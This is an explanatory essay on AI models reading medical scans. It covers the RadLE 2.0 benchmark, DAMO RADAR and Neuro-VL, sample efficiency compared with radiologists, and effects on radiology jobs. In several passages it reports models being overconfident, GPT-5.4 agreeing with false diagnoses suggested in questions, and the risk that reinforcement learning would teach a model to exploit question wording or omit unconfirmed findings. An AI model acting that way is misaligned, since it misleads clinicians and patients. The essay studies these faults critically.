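The second version of the test, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also measures whether readers know when they are likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. With a maximum of 2,000 points, each case is worth up to 10, so a fully confident answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

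10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)

points. Guessing therefore costs points whenever the reader is more likely to be wrong than right.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to get 75 per cent right to match the radiologists and 69 per cent to match Claude. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on plain accuracy, so much of the models' remaining gap comes from confident mistakes. The researchers found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

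Other tests give mixed results. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) report in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* that AI can now reach the standard of Japan's specialist exam by reading the images directly. But in the mammogram study, the general-purpose models chose the right category only 31 to 45 per cent of the time and made the right biopsy decision 61 to 75 per cent of the time, well below the radiologists.

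Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems on 32 real patients and found that the models stop analysing an image after the first finding. That is dangerous in a hospital, where a patient with an obvious broken rib may also have a small tumour. Each RadLE case has one diagnosis, so RadLE would hardly reveal this fault.

### How RADAR learns from reports

Datta and colleagues gave the models one image per case, but a radiologist reading an abdominal CT scan has to examine hundreds of slices covering many organs. DAMO Academy's model DAMO RADAR, published in *Science* in September 2026, is designed to learn this whole job from reports. According to 新智元, its developers got the idea from watching radiologists check one organ after another.

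Earlier models matched the entire scan to the entire report. That gives a network little help with a small tumour, because it has to work out which of hundreds of slices one sentence refers to. Shui and colleagues, from the same academy, describe an earlier model that matches one organ at a time:

1. Software outlines 104 structures in the scan and groups them into 36, such as the liver and the pancreas.
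2. A language model cuts the report into passages about each structure. If the report doesn't mention an organ, the program writes that it shows no significant abnormalities.
3. One network turns the part of the scan that shows an organ into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the passage about it.
4. Training makes the two lists more alike when they belong together and less alike when the passage comes from another patient.

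For patient *i*, the network compares the image of an organ, *vᵢ*, with passages *tₖ* about the same organ from a batch of patients. Training raises the probability it gives to the patient's own passage:

P(*tᵢ* | *vᵢ*) = exp(*s*(*vᵢ*, *tᵢ*)/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*vᵢ*, *tₖ*)/τ)

Here *s* measures how similar two lists are, and τ sets how sharply the network separates good matches from poor ones. The trained model makes a diagnosis by comparing the image of the organ with one sentence that describes the disease and another that rules it out.

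The basic method treats a passage from another patient's report as wrong even when it fits the scan. If two people have healthy livers, either description suits both scans, but training would still teach the model to separate each scan from the other patient's description. This happened constantly because most individual organs in the earlier collection were normal, although only 0.2 per cent of patients had entirely normal scans. Shui and colleagues therefore adjusted the training to treat patients with the same condition as matches.

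The second step also labels anything the report omits as healthy. If a radiologist leaves out a cyst, the network learns that a kidney with a cyst is normal. With enough reports, others will mention similar cysts and partly correct this error.

The earlier model was trained and tested on data from 69,086 patients and reached an average AUC of 0.813 across 54 diseases. Matching whole scans to whole reports gave an AUC about 13 points lower, so directing the network to the relevant part of each scan made a large difference.

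### How well RADAR reads scans

The project's own page, *RADAR*, gives a training set of more than 400,000 examinations and 15 million pairs of organ images and passages, with no labelling by hand. 新智元 lists the main results:

| Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| 39,160 examinations, 146 conditions, internal test | 0.913 |
| Eight outside hospitals, 68 to 136 conditions each | about 0.895 |
| 27,267 emergency scans, 17 conditions | 0.904 |
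| Two groups with pathology results, four cancers | 0.891 to 0.984 |

The last row is the most reassuring because a model trained on radiologists' reports still did well when tested against pathologists' diagnoses. For these cancers, then, it had learned more than radiologists' writing habits. Most of the 146 conditions have no such check against pathology.

The researchers also gave scans from 300 patients to 26 radiologists from 14 institutions. RADAR did better on average than 23 of them, as the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). It outperformed all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones. In ordinary work, radiologists would also know the patients' symptoms, history and blood tests, which might help them more than it would help RADAR.

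A model with an average AUC of 0.913 is still some way from being able to work alone. Suppose every condition had this AUC and the model's scores followed bell curves of equal width for sick and healthy patients. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of healthy patients would catch about 74 per cent of cases and, across 146 conditions, raise about 14 false alarms on each scan. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent would reduce this to between one and two false alarms, but it would catch only 34 per cent of cases. The real numbers vary by condition, but a model that checks for so many conditions needs either very high accuracy on each or a person to sort through its warnings.

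### A model trained on one hospital system's brain scans

In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) collected an even larger archive of 961,683 brain, head and neck examinations, each with its report, that Michigan Medicine had stored between 1995 and 2025. They used 911,506 of the examinations to train a model, Neuro-VL, which first learned to match scans to sentences and whole summaries from the reports. The researchers then connected its vision network to an 8-billion-parameter language model and trained the two on 740,000 questions and answers that GPT-5 models had written from the reports.

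Experts questioned each early version of the model and found faults that the reports alone would not have revealed. The model's answers changed with the wording of a question, which suggested that it was picking up clues from the text. It described types of scan it had not been given. It also tended to agree with false assumptions in the question. To correct this, the researchers paired questions about one patient with another patient's scan and trained the model to point out the mismatch.

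They then tested Neuro-VL on later scans from Michigan and on 24 public collections from 21 countries. It beat GPT-5.4 on 16 of 17 sets of questions, by an average of 15.9 percentage points. On children's scans, it got 89.2 per cent right and GPT-5.4 got 61.8. Zhao and colleagues also tried to mislead both models:

| Scan and request | Neuro-VL succeeds | GPT-5.4 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scan, neutral question | 96.1% | 87.7% |
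| Normal scan, question assumes disease | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal scan, question assumes disease in a particular place | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Tumour or stroke, correct diagnosis suggested | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Tumour or stroke, wrong diagnosis suggested | 90.2% | 44.5% |

GPT-5.4 was almost always right when the question supplied the right answer, but wrong more than half the time when it supplied a wrong one. It seems to have relied more on the question's wording than on the scan. Neuro-VL had been trained to resist exactly this kind of question, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in how well the two models interpret scans.

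The study's main weakness is that it doesn't compare Neuro-VL with radiologists. For most of the public collections with marked lesions, the researchers also left out cases with lesions below the median size to make the lesions easier to see. The results show that a small model with a hospital archive can beat a much more general model without one, but not how close the small model's performance is to a specialist's.

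### Counting the scans a person reads

We can only estimate how many scans a trainee reads. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital in Hangzhou that helped to build RADAR, told 新智元 that a senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes to read an abdominal CT scan. At 25 minutes per scan, a doctor working eight hours a day, 230 days a year, would read about 4,400 scans a year. A trainee reads more slowly but also sees colleagues' cases and teaching examples. In the table, we assume that these two differences cancel out and that training lasts four years.

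| Scans read at this pace | Number | RADAR's archive compared | Neuro-VL's training set compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year on one part of the body | 4,400 | 90 times | 210 times |
| Four years of training | 18,000 | 23 times | 52 times |
| Thirty-year career | 132,000 | 3 times | 7 times |

The first row is probably the fairest comparison, since trainees divide their years among the chest, the brain, the abdomen and the rest of the body. X-rays take much less time to read than CT scans, so a trainee's total number of examinations could be several times higher. The trainee also starts with a medical degree and two decades of visual experience, while Neuro-VL's language model was already pretrained on text.

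By this estimate, the gap in radiology is about two orders of magnitude, compared with almost five for language. RADAR may also have needed fewer than its 400,000 scans. The earlier organ-matching model's collection held about 16 years' worth of reading at the same pace, and its average AUC was 0.10 lower than RADAR's. The two models checked for different conditions and differed in other ways, so the number of scans may not account for the whole difference in AUC. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that RADAR could have learned the task from one year's worth of scans.

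People don't learn to read difficult scans quickly either. RadLE's trainees had finished medical school and still got only about half the cases right, far fewer than the certified radiologists did. Learning this skill seems to take anyone thousands of examples.

### Locked archives or poor eyesight

General-purpose models could do badly on scans because they learn inefficiently, because they were trained on hardly any scans, or because they process images poorly. Neuro-VL's results favour the second explanation, because it beat GPT-5.4 with a small language model and a fairly ordinary training method. Privacy rules keep most hospital scans off the internet, so companies that train on web data get few complete examinations with their reports.

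Medical training alone does not bring the same benefit. Zhao and colleagues also tested three open models built for medicine or radiology, and all did worse than Google's general-purpose Gemma 4. In RadLE 2.0, medical models gave an answer in nearly every case and were often wrong. These models may have been trained on the wrong data or too little of it, and most are small.

Training on a hospital archive doesn't guarantee a lead over general-purpose models. *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (Sidharthan, 2026) describes NeuroVFM, an earlier model from the Michigan group. On the newer test by Zhao and colleagues, NeuroVFM scored about 7 points below GPT-5.4. NeuroVFM was at a disadvantage because it can only list findings, so GPT-5.4 had to answer the questions from those lists. Still, general-purpose models are improving quickly, and none is publicly known to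 have been trained on an archive like Michigan's.

That improvement makes more sense if part of the problem is perception. Datta and colleagues found that letting GPT-5 reason for longer made little difference to its RadLE score, which fits this explanation because extra reasoning is little help to a model that has misread the image.

The mammogram study also hints that the models could judge a lesion better than they could find it. When they received images with masks, which presumably directed them to the relevant area, the best of them estimated the chance of cancer about as well as the radiologists, who had no masks.

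Poor perception and lack of data are hard to separate, because a network learns from scans how to see a faint tumour. One way to tell them apart would be to give a general-purpose model increasing numbers of hospital scans and measure how fast its score rises. Lack of access would explain most of the gap if a few thousand scans were enough, but sample efficiency would matter more if the model needed hundreds of thousands. RADAR and Neuro-VL suggest that it would need the larger number, but their developers had no reason to find out how few scans would be enough.

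### Accuracy at new hospitals

RADAR's average AUC fell only slightly at outside hospitals, from 0.913 to about 0.895, although those hospitals checked fewer conditions. Neuro-VL kept its lead over GPT-5.4 on collections from many countries. Training on hundreds of thousands of ordinary scans probably helps models work at new sites, because those scans already cover different machines, settings and patients. Michigan's training scans came from imaging centres across the United States.

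Narrower systems can be much less dependable. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports that prostate models can match experts across several countries, but their performance collapses at hospitals with poor scans. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared general-purpose models with smaller ones trained to judge whether two medical images line up. The small models did as well or better on the tasks they were trained for, but their skill carried over much less well to new settings.

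A radiologist who changes hospitals also has to get used to new machines, but usually does so in days or weeks, without needing a new archive of scans. Adapting this quickly is a form of sample efficiency too, since the new hospital's scans are the extra data. Models with broad training seem to be improving at it fastest, as with the office skills that carried over from one task to another.

### Practising against a report

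Developers could also let a model practise on scans with reinforcement learning. With GRPO, for example, it would write several reports on the same scan and learn from the better ones. The hard part is deciding which reports are better. Multiple-choice questions would give a simple verifier, but with six options, a model guessing without seeing the scan would still be right a sixth of the time. It could also learn to exploit the wording, as Neuro-VL's early versions apparently did even without reinforcement learning.

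Zhao and colleagues built an AI judge that could grade whole reports, but they used it only for testing and trained Neuro-VL to imitate written answers. The judge compares two reports against the radiologist's original and picks the one that covers more of the important findings and makes fewer unsupported claims. They checked its choices against three clinicians' preferences on 200 examinations. If the judge were used as a reward, a model that found a tumour the radiologist had missed would score lower for making an unsupported claim, and more training would make it more likely to leave such tumours out of its reports.

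A proof checker never has this problem, because it can catch a mistake that no mathematician has noticed. Training a model against reports could probably still teach it to be thorough, since reports usually list several findings and ClinEdge reported that models stop after one. Scoring like that of RadLE 2.0 could also teach it to decline cases it was likely to get wrong. But neither would teach it to find what most radiologists miss. Developers would need later scans, operations or pathology results for that, as PANDA's developers did.

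### Rare diseases

The claim about sample efficiency should be easiest to confirm with rare diseases, because examples are scarce however much money is spent collecting them. A condition that affects 1 in 10,000 patients would appear about 40 times in an archive of 400,000 scans. PANDA had a similarly small number of examples of its rarest type of abnormality, and it was less accurate on uncommon types.

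A trainee who read 4,400 scans would have only about a one in three chance of seeing a case of that condition. Radiologists still learn to recognise such diseases from a paragraph in a textbook, a few pictures and a teacher who points out the important detail. They already know what normal tissue looks like and how a tumour or an infection behaves, so a new disease is mostly a new combination of things they have seen before.

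Models can benefit from earlier experience in a similar way. *Pillar-0* (2025) presents a model that, after training on a hospital archive, learned to detect bleeding in the brain with a twentieth of the data that the next most sample-efficient model needed. *A fully open AI foundation model applied to chest radiography* describes Ark+, which, after training on expert labels from many collections of chest X-rays, can learn rare conditions from a few samples. The initial training takes a few hundred thousand scans, but each further disease needs far fewer.

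Bleeding in the brain is common, however, and developers can choose which rare conditions to report. Neither result shows that a model can learn to recognise a disease from one textbook page, as a radiologist might. General-purpose models were trained on the textbooks, but their RadLE results suggest they have trouble connecting the written descriptions to the images.

RadLE is the best evidence so far that people have an advantage on unusual cases, but it doesn't really test very rare diseases, because both radiologists who chose the cases had seen such cases within the previous five years. The same two radiologists also decided what counted as the right diagnosis, which may favour radiologists with similar training. Radiologists' lead in accuracy has shrunk from 53 points over GPT-5 to very little over Gemini 3 Pro on the newer test. If their advantage came only from learning efficiently,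 it should not have shrunk so fast unless companies trained their models on many more scans in the meantime.

The opposite weakness is clearest in tools built to detect one thing. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of published comparisons, reports that commercial fracture detectors find 87 to 92 per cent of fractures. But in one emergency department, such a tool found only 60 per cent of dislocations and 25 per cent of joint effusions (build-ups of fluid). A doctor who can spot a hairline fracture would rarely miss a dislocated shoulder in the same image.

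### Hinton's prediction and radiologists' jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 the best general-purpose model scored 30 per cent on the RadLE benchmark. A model that could beat most radiologists at reading abdominal scans appeared only in 2026, and hospitals still have more work than their radiologists can handle. According to The Decoder, Hinton had to take back his prediction because he had reduced the job to image analysis.

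Faster reading need not reduce the number of jobs. With RADAR's help, radiologists in the reader study spent 30.7 per cent less time on each scan and increased their sensitivity by about 10 per cent. A department that saved that much time on every scan could read 44 per cent more scans with the same staff, and would not need to dismiss anyone if demand grew by as much. Xiao's department already handles 4,000 to 5,000 CT scans a day, and its doctors asked how soon they could have RADAR installed.

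Hospitals also have good reasons to keep a radiologist involved even when the software is strong. In one comparison from the review, two fracture detectors working alone were right about 92 to 93 per cent of the time, while radiologists using AI were right 97.6 per cent of the time. Someone also has to be responsible for a missed tumour. Courts and medical boards know how to hold a doctor responsible, but a hospital that let software sign its reports would have to agree with the developer on who pays for mistakes. These reasons would remain even if a model learned as efficiently as a person.

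Radiologists are starting to share the writing of reports with AI. Aidoc's First Read, for example, drafts reports for radiologists to correct. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of the tool on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, in which radiologists who used it made significantly fewer major errors.

Xiao worries that young doctors who write nearly expert reports with AI fall back to their old level without it. A Polish study of colonoscopies, mentioned in The Decoder, found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they began using AI regularly, and in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without it afterwards. Xiao wants doctors to read each scan before comparing their answer with the model's. That order would also protect the quality of the reports used as training labels. If radiologists mostly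 approve AI drafts, new models will train on reports that repeat earlier models' mistakes, and the errors will no longer average out across thousands of independent readers.
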